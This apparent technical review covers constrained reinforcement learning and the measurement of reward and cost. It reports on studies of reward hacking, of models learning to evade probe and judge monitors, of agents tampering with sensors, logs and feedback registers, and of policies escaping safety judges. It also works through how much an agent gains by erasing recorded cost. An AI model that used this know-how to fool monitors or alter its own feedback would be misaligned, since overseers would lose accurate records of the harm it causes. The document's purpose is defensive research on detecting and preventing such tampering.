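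The theory assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. Once the assistant always tries the installation and hides its errors, every silent log comes from a failed installation, but the evaluator still puts the chance of failure at 50%. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Real evaluators don't, but showing them audited logs from the current policy would make their beliefs more accurate.

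The training algorithm could also take the evaluator's beliefs into account. This approach found the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the successes to luck. In the remaining test, the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the returns. The method needs an accurate model of what each evaluator believes, which is hard to get outside a toy problem. It also assumes that evaluators estimate expected returns, which Lang and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

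### Monitors with random errors

An automated monitor can replace the human evaluator, and training can penalise whatever it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They used three environments and ran each condition ten times with different random seeds. Each environment has a flaw that rewards bad work:

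- In coding, a wrong program can collect the full reward.
- In medical chat, a wrong answer earns half credit if it agrees with the patient's mistaken diagnosis.
- In biography writing, detail counts double, so invented facts pay.

One monitor was a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the response. When a monitor flagged a response, training normally subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer, which corresponds to a fixed multiplier without a budget. Models learned to evade these realistic monitors during training.

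For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels. In the coding environment, simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the realistic ones at both suppressing reward hacking and preserving performance. The 70% result is surprising because the judge (86%) and the probe (76%) were both more accurate on test examples from before training.

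Expected rewards help explain this. A correct program earns 3, plus 0.5 for compiling, and a successful hack earns the same. A flagged attempt loses 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack has an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when hacking usually spread, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. An honest attempt therefore has an expected reward of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, which is higher than the reward for hacking.

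The same calculation works for any monitor. If it flags a share p of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, the model solves a share s of problems, and the penalty is w times the reward for correctness, honesty pays better when:

w(p − f) > 1 − s

Applying this to the detection and false-alarm rates that Wong and colleagues published gives:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest responses flagged | Expected reward, hack | Expected reward, honest attempt |
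|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Based on these figures, the judge should have come close to making honesty the higher-reward strategy, and the 70% monitor should have failed badly. In practice, the judge did no better than the 70% monitor because the judge's detection rate fell as the model adapted. The model cannot change a simulated monitor's detection rate, so it gains nothing by trying to conceal harm, as with the uniform sensor described earlier.

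The difference between random and exploitable errors also appears in training against verifiers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that consistent errors could delay learning, stop it early or destroy performance, depending on their type. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they describe, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of its questions scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But a different model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of its questions.

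A designer can't build the simulated monitor, because it starts from the true labels. Spot checks are the closest substitute, provided they find concealed harm. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. After models trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

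Choosing a stronger judge helped. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that performed similarly on the test examples, and the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the original judge. A short training run against each candidate monitor, with true labels for a sample of the results, is therefore a better way to choose one than accuracy on a fixed test set.

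### Penalty strength and easier tasks

The inequality above also shows why weak penalties fail. With a solve rate of 35%, the right-hand side is 0.65, so a penalty worth half the correctness reward can't make honesty more rewarding than hacking, even if the monitor is perfect. In the experiments, light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop reward hacking.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but models also tended to learn to escape the probe more when its signal was stronger. Signal strength correlated only weakly with escape (0.24), and more strongly with reduced hacking (0.65). Once most of the reward depends on the monitor, a model mainly learns to satisfy the monitor. In the most extreme setting, which used a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

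Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them. With probes, this made models less likely to learn to evade detection but did not stop all hacking. With judges, it did not help. Even using the true labels to discard every hack failed in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful hacks, so training still rewarded unsuccessful attempts that came with a correct solution, and the behaviour persisted. A cost for concealment should therefore cover attempts as well as successful concealment.

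Making the tasks easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared a set of coding problems that the untrained model solved 20% of the time with a set that it solved 49% of the time. The model learned to hack in every run on the harder set, but in only 60% of runs on the easier set. Hacking also appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

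With a monitor, a higher solve rate reduces the accuracy needed to satisfy the inequality. At full penalty weight, a monitor with equal false-positive and false-negative rates has to be 90% accurate for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacks when the model solves 20% of problems, but only about 76% accurate when it solves 49%. Without a monitor, a hack always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt, so the benefit of a higher solve rate must have another cause. A likely one is that the algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, so a hack's reward exceeds the average by less when many honest responses already earn the full reward.

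Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons in the other two environments, using more sensitive thresholds, easier tasks, and either a stronger judge or discarding instead of the probe penalty. In medical chat, hacking was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, the same level as in models trained without the flaw. The improved probe achieved this even though it flagged 48% of innocent responses in a test, along with 75% of hacks, so a monitor can be useful despite many false alarms.

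In biography writing, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the judge, only 32% of the biographies' claims were correct, compared with 49% for models trained without the flaw. Wong and colleagues say that no method removed all hacking without hurting performance. They tested one small model on known flaws, so the results may not carry over to larger models or unfamiliar flaws.

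### A cost that names its loopholes

A designer who knows how an agent might conceal harm can put a cost on that behaviour instead of relying on a general monitor. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this with a simulated cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid that has four dirty cells and a bin. The sensor counts cells that don't look dirty. The robot should vacuum up the dirt and take it to the bin, one unit at a time, but it can also cover dirt with a rug, or pick it up and never deliver it.

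Osei's cost names both loopholes. It adds 1 each time the robot covers dirt and 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has then gone to the bin or added 1 to the cost, so in every episode:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + cost

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the robot must deliver at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei's experiment used a fixed multiplier of 2 instead of a hard limit. Apart from a bonus that guided the robot towards its next target, the total training reward was the sensor gain minus twice the cost. By the identity above, this equals the dirt delivered minus the cost, so the robot was rewarded for delivering dirt and penalised for covering it.

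| Measure | Without the cost | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor score alone would not have distinguished the two robots. The cost stopped the robot from covering dirt, but the paper wrongly claims that it also stopped abandonment. The second robot had a recorded cost of 1 and never covered dirt, so it must have ended the episode carrying some. The figures for the first robot are also inconsistent, because a score of 23 means three dirty cells had disappeared from view, while the accounts list two.

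The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost either. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei reports that in an earlier version, in which newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, deliveries fell back towards the level without the cost. The demonstrations were evidently important, but no run used them without the cost, so how much the cost added is unknown. Osei also tested only one layout.

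The study gives no evidence about loopholes that nobody named, because this grid contains only the two that the cost covers. But a small change to the accounts shows what would happen. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under the bin, where the sensor can't see it, and let U be the number of units it hides this way. The sensor gain is now the dirt delivered plus the cost plus U, and the training reward becomes:

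dirt delivered − cost + U

Pushing a unit of dirt under the bin earns as much reward as delivering it, so training will favour pushing if it takes fewer steps. The robot didn't need to do this when covering dirt carried no penalty. Penalising covering would therefore change where the robot hides dirt without reducing how much it hides. Maass's floor layer similarly switched to work whose cost it didn't know.

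The guarantee weakens too, because the robot now has to deliver only the sensor gain minus K minus U, and no sensor records U. Adding a cost for pushing would close only that loophole. A scale in the bin would cover every route that doesn't end in the bin, including those nobody has thought of, because it measures the result the designer wants rather than particular ways to fake it.

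## Keeping the agent from altering the cost measurement

When Osei's cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug, its sensor still correctly measured what it could detect. In measurement tampering, the agent goes further and changes the sensor, its inputs or its record, so that recorded cost no longer follows true cost.

### From the contact to the training update

A contact in the warehouse passes through five stages before it changes the policy. At each stage, the designer should ask what the agent's actions could alter:

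| Stage | What happens | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The robot touches a shelf | Touch fewer shelves, which is the purpose of the constraint |
| Sensor | The bumper switch closes | Wedge a box against the bumper so that the switch stays open |
| Transmission | The robot sends the count by radio | Park a metal trolley in front of the receiver |
| Storage | A computer adds the count to a log | Reset the counter, or edit the log |
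| Training update | A program compares the average with the budget and moves the multiplier | Change the budget, the multiplier or the program |

A robot that controls only its wheels can't edit a log file, but a software agent may be able to if it can run commands on the computer that stores the file. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) adds that high-level actions make tampering easier to discover by chance, because one instruction to a lower-level controller can start a long sequence of movements.

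Tampering can start by accident. A robot that drives at random may knock a camera askew, and if the recorded cost then falls, training makes the same movement more likely.

### What an erased cost is worth

The policy update maximises reward minus λ times recorded cost, so erasing one unit of recorded cost raises this objective by λ. If the erasure also lowers reward by k, the objective still rises whenever λ is greater than k.

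If the highest-reward policy already stays under budget, λ settles at zero and the agent gains nothing by erasing costs. When the budget binds, λ is normally positive and, for small changes, equals the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra budget. In the earlier example with a perfect sensor and a budget of 0.2, fast driving earned 10 for 1 unit of harm, harmless slow driving earned 3, and λ settled at 7. If the robot could erase 0.1 units of recorded cost per step without losing reward, it would drive fast 30% of the time instead of 20%, and its reward would rise by 0.1 × 7, from 4.4 to 5.1. With a budget of 1, it would already drive fast all the time, so erasing costs would not raise its reward.

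Suppose the warehouse also has a button that resets the contact counter. Pressing it takes one step, earns no reward and removes up to five contacts from the record.

| | No button | Button within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Driving fast | 20% | 86.7% |
| Driving slowly | 80% | 0% |
| Pressing the button | 0% | 13.3% |
| Recorded cost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier | 7 | 1.67 |
| Reward | 4.4 | 8.67 |
| True harm | 0.2 | 0.87 |

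The low multiplier in the last column results from the tampering, so a designer shouldn't take it as evidence that the robot has little reason to tamper. A budget that doesn't bind at the end of training can also create an incentive to tamper earlier, because the first policies often exceed the budget and push λ above zero.

### An agent that could reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested how an agent responds to a penalty for tampering. In the main task, the agent had 640 steps to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and a second, "satiation" reward loosely modelled on hunger.

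The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and, in the runs described here, grew by 1/160 per step until the matching event relieved it. The "drive" was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. The satiation reward at each step was the drop in the drive since the previous step. Over an episode, these rewards added up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent could never collect more than 0.75 in total.

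Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero, and gave the agent a fixed penalty each time it used the action. Metoyer tested each penalty size in 20 training runs with different random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in an average of at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

| Price per use | Runs solved | Share of steps spent tampering (median) | Episode length (median) |
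|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

Without the tampering action, the agent solved the task in all 20 runs. With no satiation reward, it solved the task in 11. The satiation reward therefore helped when the agent could not reset its needs directly, but did more harm than good when it could.

Metoyer worked out the best plan for a smaller grid to find how large a penalty would make tampering no longer worthwhile. Without a penalty, the best plan includes tampering once, at the start, and still reaches the goal. The gain is only about 0.012, because the total satiation reward has the same limit with or without tampering, and the agent gets most of the relief anyway when it takes the key and opens the door. When the penalty is above 0.0114, the best plan doesn't include tampering.

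The price of 0.01 is just below this threshold and 0.1 is well above it, but Metoyer tested no prices in between. The small grid also leaves out the need for new views, so training may recover only at a price above 0.0114.

The threshold doesn't explain why the agents failed below it, since the best plan reaches the goal at every tampering price. The agents had failed to learn this more rewarding behaviour. At a price of 0.01, trained agents tampered about 27 times per episode and usually didn't reach the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the full-size task and found that, when tampering was free, the best plan that reached the goal had a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout, while a plan that didn't reach it could have a return of at most 0.75.

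Metoyer suggests that an almost random policy already uses the reset often enough to collect most of the satiation reward, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He didn't test this explanation. He had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a price of 0.1.

The experiment used a reward and a fixed penalty, not a cost budget, and only one learning algorithm. Tampering without a penalty had the same effect in a second task, which the agent solved in 0 of 20 runs with the tampering action and 20 of 20 without it. When tampering is easy, designers of constrained systems therefore can't rely on a calculation showing that the best policy wouldn't tamper. Removing the action also worked better than penalizing it. Average success over all of training was 90% without the action, 82% with a penalty of 1 and 60% with a penalty of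 0.1.

### A price on tampering needs a sensor for tampering

Metoyer's program could penalize every use of the reset because the reset was a labelled action. In a warehouse, no action is labelled as wedging a box against a bumper, so the designer needs a second sensor to detect tampering. If that sensor catches a fraction q of tampering cases, a penalty of c averages only q × c per case. With a detection rate of 10%, a penalty of 0.1 averages 0.01, the level at which only 3 of Metoyer's 20 runs succeeded.

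In the example with the reset button, a price that is too low has no effect on the harm. Let C be the average price the robot pays per press:

1. Driving fast scores 10 − λ, and pressing the button scores 5λ − C.
2. The multiplier settles where the two are equal, at λ = (10 + C)/6.
3. While this is below 7, driving fast scores more than the 3 for driving slowly. The robot therefore keeps pressing the button on 13.3% of steps, and the true harm stays at 0.87.
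4. When C reaches 32, λ reaches 7. Above that price, the robot stops pressing and drives slowly 80% of the time.

An average penalty of 20, for example, would lower the reward from 8.67 to 6 and leave the harm unchanged. If the second sensor detects half of the presses, the designer has to set a penalty of more than 64 per press.

The agent may also be able to tamper with the second sensor, or with its readings before they reach the training update. Erasing one record of tampering saves the agent the full penalty c, so raising c gives it more reason to tamper with the second sensor. A third sensor that monitors the second has the same weakness. Adding sensors helps only if each is harder for the agent to tamper with than the last, or if at least one is out of its reach.

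The agent may also switch to a kind of tampering that the second sensor doesn't detect. Kumar and colleagues note that penalising tampering works only if the designer can detect every form of it, and they expect detection to be harder in the real world than in their simulator.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards and costs reach the training process unaltered. Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab to study what happens when that assumption fails. In this simulated 3D world, feedback reaches the agent through "registers", which are objects the agent can push or carry. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the difference between their positions represents the feedback value.

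In the measurement path, a meter takes a quantity, such as the current score, from the simulator and writes it to one register. A feedback provider, which represents the human supervisor, reads that register and writes the feedback to a second one. The agent learns from the second register but can move both registers.

If the agent moves the block that normally represents the value, the error lasts until the next number arrives, whereas moving the base block shifts every later reading by the same amount. In a CMDP, a shift that lowered every recorded cost by a constant would act mainly through the multiplier. The policy update would still rank the actions by cost correctly, because every action's recorded cost would drop equally. But the average recorded cost would fall below the budget, causing the multiplier to fall too.

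Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in a task where the reward comes from collecting apples:

- An agent that learned from the reward in the register went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.
- An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, with a somewhat lower return than the demonstrator's.
- An agent that chose each action by a supervisor's estimate of its value mostly collected apples. When it came close enough to a register to change the estimate immediately, it picked the register up.

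These are descriptions of behaviour, without counts or repeated runs. REALab can measure the true return and the difference between the number written to a register and the number read from it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that neither measurement distinguishes active tampering from a failure to keep the register working.

Kumar and colleagues also list REALab's limitations. Agents could solve the tasks without ever discovering the registers, and they never discovered tampering if the blocks were too far away, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. Each register could hold only one number, and an agent couldn't corrupt it only for particular actions. Agents also had no way to alter their own code. In the researchers' view, a method that fails in REALab is therefore unlikely to be safe elsewhere, but passing is only weak evidence that a method is safe.

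### Recognising tampering when every sensor agrees

A designer could use several sensors and suspect tampering when they disagree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the harder case in which tampering makes every sensor report a good outcome.

They built four collections of texts, each with several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. In the simplest, a short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector then run code that changes the vault, and three measurements check the diamond's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, an equally hard rock has replaced the diamond, and new code fakes the other two measurements. The other collections consist of stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, texts that go through a series of edits, and programs that may pass their tests without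 being correct.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the measurements using both trusted examples, where the measurements are always right, and untrusted ones, where some are wrong. The second stage is meant to turn the model into a classifier that separates genuinely good outcomes from faked ones, without giving it the true outcomes. The classifier is scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

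One method uses the examples in which the measurements disagree. These often come from tampering that only partly worked, so a classifier can learn from them what tampering looks like. This method did best on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the edited texts, but it still fell well short of a classifier trained on the true outcomes. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines. (According to the paper's text, none came close to the classifier trained on true outcomes, but according to its summary table, all four did.) No new method helped with the programs that may pass their tests, which Roger and colleagues consider the most realistic collection.

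The researchers describe the collections as artificial. They produced the false measurements themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, and two of the four collections contain no strong evidence of failed attempts. None of the methods gives calibrated scores, so a designer couldn't convert their scores directly into a cost.

In later experiments, models learned to tamper during training. Metoyer cites Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that language models trained in exploitable environments can go on to tamper with their own reward, and Africa and Ting (2025), who found that models inflated their own grades when those grades set the reward. Metoyer's study adds repeated runs over a range of prices. REALab, the 2023 benchmarks and the satiation study have no cost budget, so they don't show how often agents would tamper under one.

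### Costs that an outsider falsifies

An outside attacker can also corrupt the cost signal. Training reinforces an agent's tampering because tampering raises the agent's score, whereas an attacker has a separate aim, such as damaging the system. The attacker may falsify costs upwards as well as downwards, whatever the value of the multiplier.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, calculate how much such an attacker can change what an agent learns. They study Q-learning without a budget, so the agent only minimises cost. It learns a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total discounted cost it expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The attacker always falsifies the cost of a given action in a given state in the same way, which makes the attack hard to notice.

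Let δ be the largest change to any cost, and x the largest resulting change to any Q-value. A Q-value is the immediate cost plus γ times a later Q-value, so x ≤ δ + γx. Rearranging gives:

x ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

This bound has the same form as the earlier one on missed cost. With γ = 0.8, a Q-value can change by at most five times the largest falsification.

In one example, an agent controls a reservoir valve at three water levels, and an attacker wants it to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which would cause a flood. The Q-values for opening and shutting the valve at that level differ by 35.3, so at least one has to move by about 17.66 before their order changes. The attacker must therefore change some cost by at least (1 − 0.8) × 17.66, or about 3.53, though that may not be enough. If the attacker can alter only the cost of shutting the valve when the reservoir is full, the change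 has to be about 35.

An attacker may be able to change the agent's policy in a state even if the sensor is protected there. Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who can alter costs by any amount, but only when the reservoir is full, can still make the agent open the valve at the lowest water level, where the best policy keeps it shut to store water.

Small falsifications can also change a policy completely when two actions have nearly equal Q-values. In a CMDP, a binding budget often moves the multiplier to a point where two actions tie. At λ = 7, the warehouse robot scores 3 whether it drives fast or slowly. If an attacker lowers the recorded cost of fast driving from 1 to 0.9 and the multiplier stays fixed, fast driving scores 3.7 and the robot drives fast all the time. If the multiplier can adjust, it rises until the average recorded cost is back at 0.2. The robot then drives fast about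 22% of the time, so the true harm increases only from 0.2 to 0.22.

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) also considers attackers who jam the channel so that no cost arrives. Its suggested defences are discarding corrupted readings, protecting messages with cryptography and keeping a backup channel. In a constrained system, a discarded reading must not count as zero, because corrupting it would then erase the cost. Cryptography can reveal that someone changed a message in transit, but it can't detect a wrong reading from a wedged bumper sensor, because the message itself is genuine.

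### What each protection assumes

| Protection | Stages it protects | What it assumes | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Any stage out of the agent's reach | The designer has found every route to it | Tampering with people or objects the task involves |
| Append-only log | Storage | Entries are correct when they arrive | False or missing readings |
| Redundant sensors | Sensor and transmission | No single behaviour disables them all | Coordinated tampering |
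| Missing reading counts as a violation | Sensor and transmission | The computer can tell "no reading" from "no harm" | A false low reading |
| Objective without the incentive | All, in principle | The training method keeps tampering from raising the score | Accidental damage, and errors in the method |

Physical separation is common in robotics, where the machines that compute rewards are often outside the robot's working area. Training only on data collected beforehand also limits tampering. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, most realistic systems would alternate between collecting data and training, which gives the agent new chances to tamper. Separation is hardest when the feedback comes from people the agent has to talk to as part of its task.

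An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If the contacts were recorded in this kind of log, the agent couldn't erase them by pressing the reset button. The training program has to calculate the cost from the log, not from a counter that the agent can reset.

Redundant sensors protect the cost measurement better if the computer uses the higher reading instead of the average. Disabling one of two sensors halves the average, but it doesn't change the higher reading as long as the other sensor still detects the harm. Using the higher reading does cause more false alarms. Two sensors that each give a false alarm on 1% of steps can together give one on up to 2%. The sensors should also be of different types, such as a bumper switch and an overhead camera, because one box could block two identical switches.

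The computer should treat a missing reading as a violation and record the highest cost the step could have had, so that the agent can't lower its recorded cost by blocking the sensor. This requires a numbered message at every step, even harmless ones, whereas the simple bumper sends nothing both when nothing happens and when it is broken. Ordinary faults also use up the budget. If the radio loses 1% of messages and the highest cost is 1, the losses contribute an average of 0.01 per step to the recorded cost, against a budget of 0.2. If it loses 3% and the highest cost is 10, they contribute 0.3, and no policy can meet the budget.

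The last approach changes the training objective so that tampering doesn't raise the agent's score. Kumar and colleagues list several proposals but give no results for them. In one, the agent judges future plans by its current reward function, so a plan to replace that function gains nothing. In another, called decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another that it chose independently. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corruption doesn't systematically favour that action.

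A designer could apply the first idea to costs by training a cost model on secure data, freezing it and using its predictions in place of live readings. The agent would then gain nothing by altering the sensor. But if the model misses a type of harm, the recorded cost will omit that harm too, and new readings will no longer correct the error. To find such errors, the designer would still need measurements that the agent can't alter.

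## Checking a trained policy for unrecorded harm

Even a sensor that the agent can't alter may miss harm, so a designer has to check the trained policy with a reference sensor, meaning one that training never used. This could be another instrument, a different classifier or a person who inspects the shelves.

### Why recorded cost can't test itself

As the earlier examples showed, a policy can meet its budget while doing several times the harm the budget was meant to allow. Testing it on new episodes with the same sensor doesn't reveal this, because the sensor misses the same kinds of harm.

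Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how far the record can differ from the truth. In their system, a small language model answers questions and a larger model verifies the answers. Users receive the answers that the larger model accepts. It replaces the rest, and the small model then trains on the replacements. The researchers used school maths problems and withheld the correct solutions from the verifier, then used those solutions to calculate the true error rate.

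According to the verifier, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Training was making the small model worse, and no statistic based on the verifier's verdicts showed this. If a share q of the small model's answers are wrong and the verifier accepts a share β of those, then a share qβ of the model's answers are errors that the verifier's records count as correct.

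This was a single run of fine-tuning on corrected answers, so the size of the gap may differ under constrained reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison without training, β rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for one 28 times larger, with the same verifier. The larger models made subtler mistakes. A detection rate measured on a weak early policy may therefore be too high for a more capable one.

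Four checks use evidence from outside the training record. Here they are in the order a designer would normally run them:

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the training sensor with a reference sensor, on the first and final policies | Whether the training sensor now misses more harm | Harm that both sensors miss |
| Count the incidents that each sensor found and that both found | Roughly how many both missed, if their errors are independent | Harm in a shared blind spot |
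| Audit random episodes thoroughly | An upper limit on the share of harmful episodes | Harm the auditor can't recognise |
| Search for failures on purpose | That a particular failure is possible | How often it happens, or that no others exist |

### Comparing the first and final policies

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, recommends measuring a verifier's errors on both the first and the last version of a policy, using the same labelling method for both. It also recommends scoring both versions with verifiers that were not used in training, to see how much of the apparent improvement also appears in those scores.

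The earlier robot with detection rates of 0.9 forwards and 0.1 in reverse shows what this comparison can reveal. Suppose the reference sensor measures the true harm correctly:

| | Without the constraint | After constrained training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost | 0.9 | 0.2 | −78% |
| Reference cost | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% | −70 points |

The survey divides the improvement on the held-out measure by the improvement on the training measure, so 1 means full confirmation and 0 means none. The result here is 0. For costs, percentage changes are easier to interpret. If a sensor always records half the harm, the recorded cost might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 while the actual harm falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The survey's ratio would be 2, even though both fell by 60%.

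Both sensors have to score episodes from the policy under test, because accuracy measured on other material may not apply. The survey cites one verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and computer-generated video of the same tasks.

### A validation protocol for automated safety judges

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) applies this kind of comparison to language models. It mainly studies Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a response with p = 0.02 passes as safe with a confidence of 0.98. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, the system can send the response to a stronger judge. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes as safe with a confidence of at least τ, so the stronger judge never receives it.

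They track two quantities during training:

share passed = confident misses / harmful responses

amount passed = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

A reference judge decides which responses are harmful. The share is the fraction of these harmful responses that the training judge confidently passes, and the amount is the share multiplied by the proportion of all responses that are harmful. Lee and colleagues call it concentration when the share rises and the amount falls, because training is removing the harm that the training judge catches faster than the harm it misses. They call it escape when the amount rises, because the policy is producing more harm that the training judge confidently passes.

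Two of their runs show the difference, with averages from the first 50 training steps and from steps 150 to 299:

| Run | Harmful responses | Share passed | Amount passed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 − p | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | Concentration |
| Yes-or-no reward | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | Escape |

For a cost sensor, the share passed corresponds to one minus the detection rate, and the amount passed to the missed cost. The warehouse robot in the previous table is an example of escape, because its missed cost rose from 0.1 to 0.8 per step.

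The protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, the team fixes the question it will ask the judge and the threshold τ. It uses the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. For Jev this was 0.93.
2. The team tests the judge on responses that people have already labelled. Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, and had no confident false alarms. Adding a sentence that claimed the response was safe, or a similar remark, changed at most 1.7% of its verdicts on harmful responses.
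3. The team trains a policy, and two reference judges score its responses without affecting the reward. If the 95% interval for the change in the amount passed lies entirely below zero, the judge passes this stage. An interval entirely above zero indicates escape, and the team needs another judge or another form of reward. If the interval includes zero, or if the second reference judge shows a significant rise, the decision moves to the last stage.
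4. Two people label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps.

Moving to a new version of the judge means repeating the second and third stages and checking that the old threshold still works. Switching to a different judge means repeating all four stages. Rescoring the 4,324 test examples with a new version of Jev cost $0.14 and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 before, so the update barely changed the weakness.

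Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance. They drew the other criteria from the same experiments, so those experiments don't test the criteria independently. The judge also supplied a reward rather than a cost with a budget.

### Concentration with one reward and escape with another

The experiments used two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families. When these were trained with the probability reward, 1 − p, the amount passed fell in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge. The fall was statistically clear in seven runs, and the other four went to the human audit under the protocol. The share passed rose in most of the 11 runs.

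The yes-or-no reward used the same judge but was 1 when p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount passed rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A standard benchmark would not have revealed this increase. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs.

The algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups with the coarser yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward. This difference may have contributed to the escape, but the experiments don't establish the cause. A later breakdown found a significant rise only on medical and mental-health prompts, and the second reference judge didn't confirm that rise.

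Another experiment exposed an error in the main reference judge, Qwen3Guard. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Qwen3Guard's labels showed almost no change in the amount passed. Labels from the second reference judge, gpt-oss, showed a rise in both runs, which was significant in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind that rise began with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 responses unsafe.

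The human audit, which covered two of the runs with the probability reward, found errors in the other direction. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the auditors labeled only 8 (13.3%) as harmful in their final labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstated the amount of confidently passed harm by a factor of seven to nine.

The human labels are uncertain too. Agreement between the two annotators was weak (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so raises the 13.3% figure to 33.3%. All the audited responses came from the end of training, so the audit helps to correct the final level of missed harm, but the evidence that this level fell during training comes entirely from the reference judges. Auditing the first policy as well would have tested this decline.

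### Sensors that miss the same harm

A second sensor adds less than its accuracy suggests if it fails on the same cases as the first. Lee and colleagues tested this with Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, set to pass the same proportion of uncertain cases to a stronger judge. It confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful responses (10.9%). If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses Jev missed, but it missed 15. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

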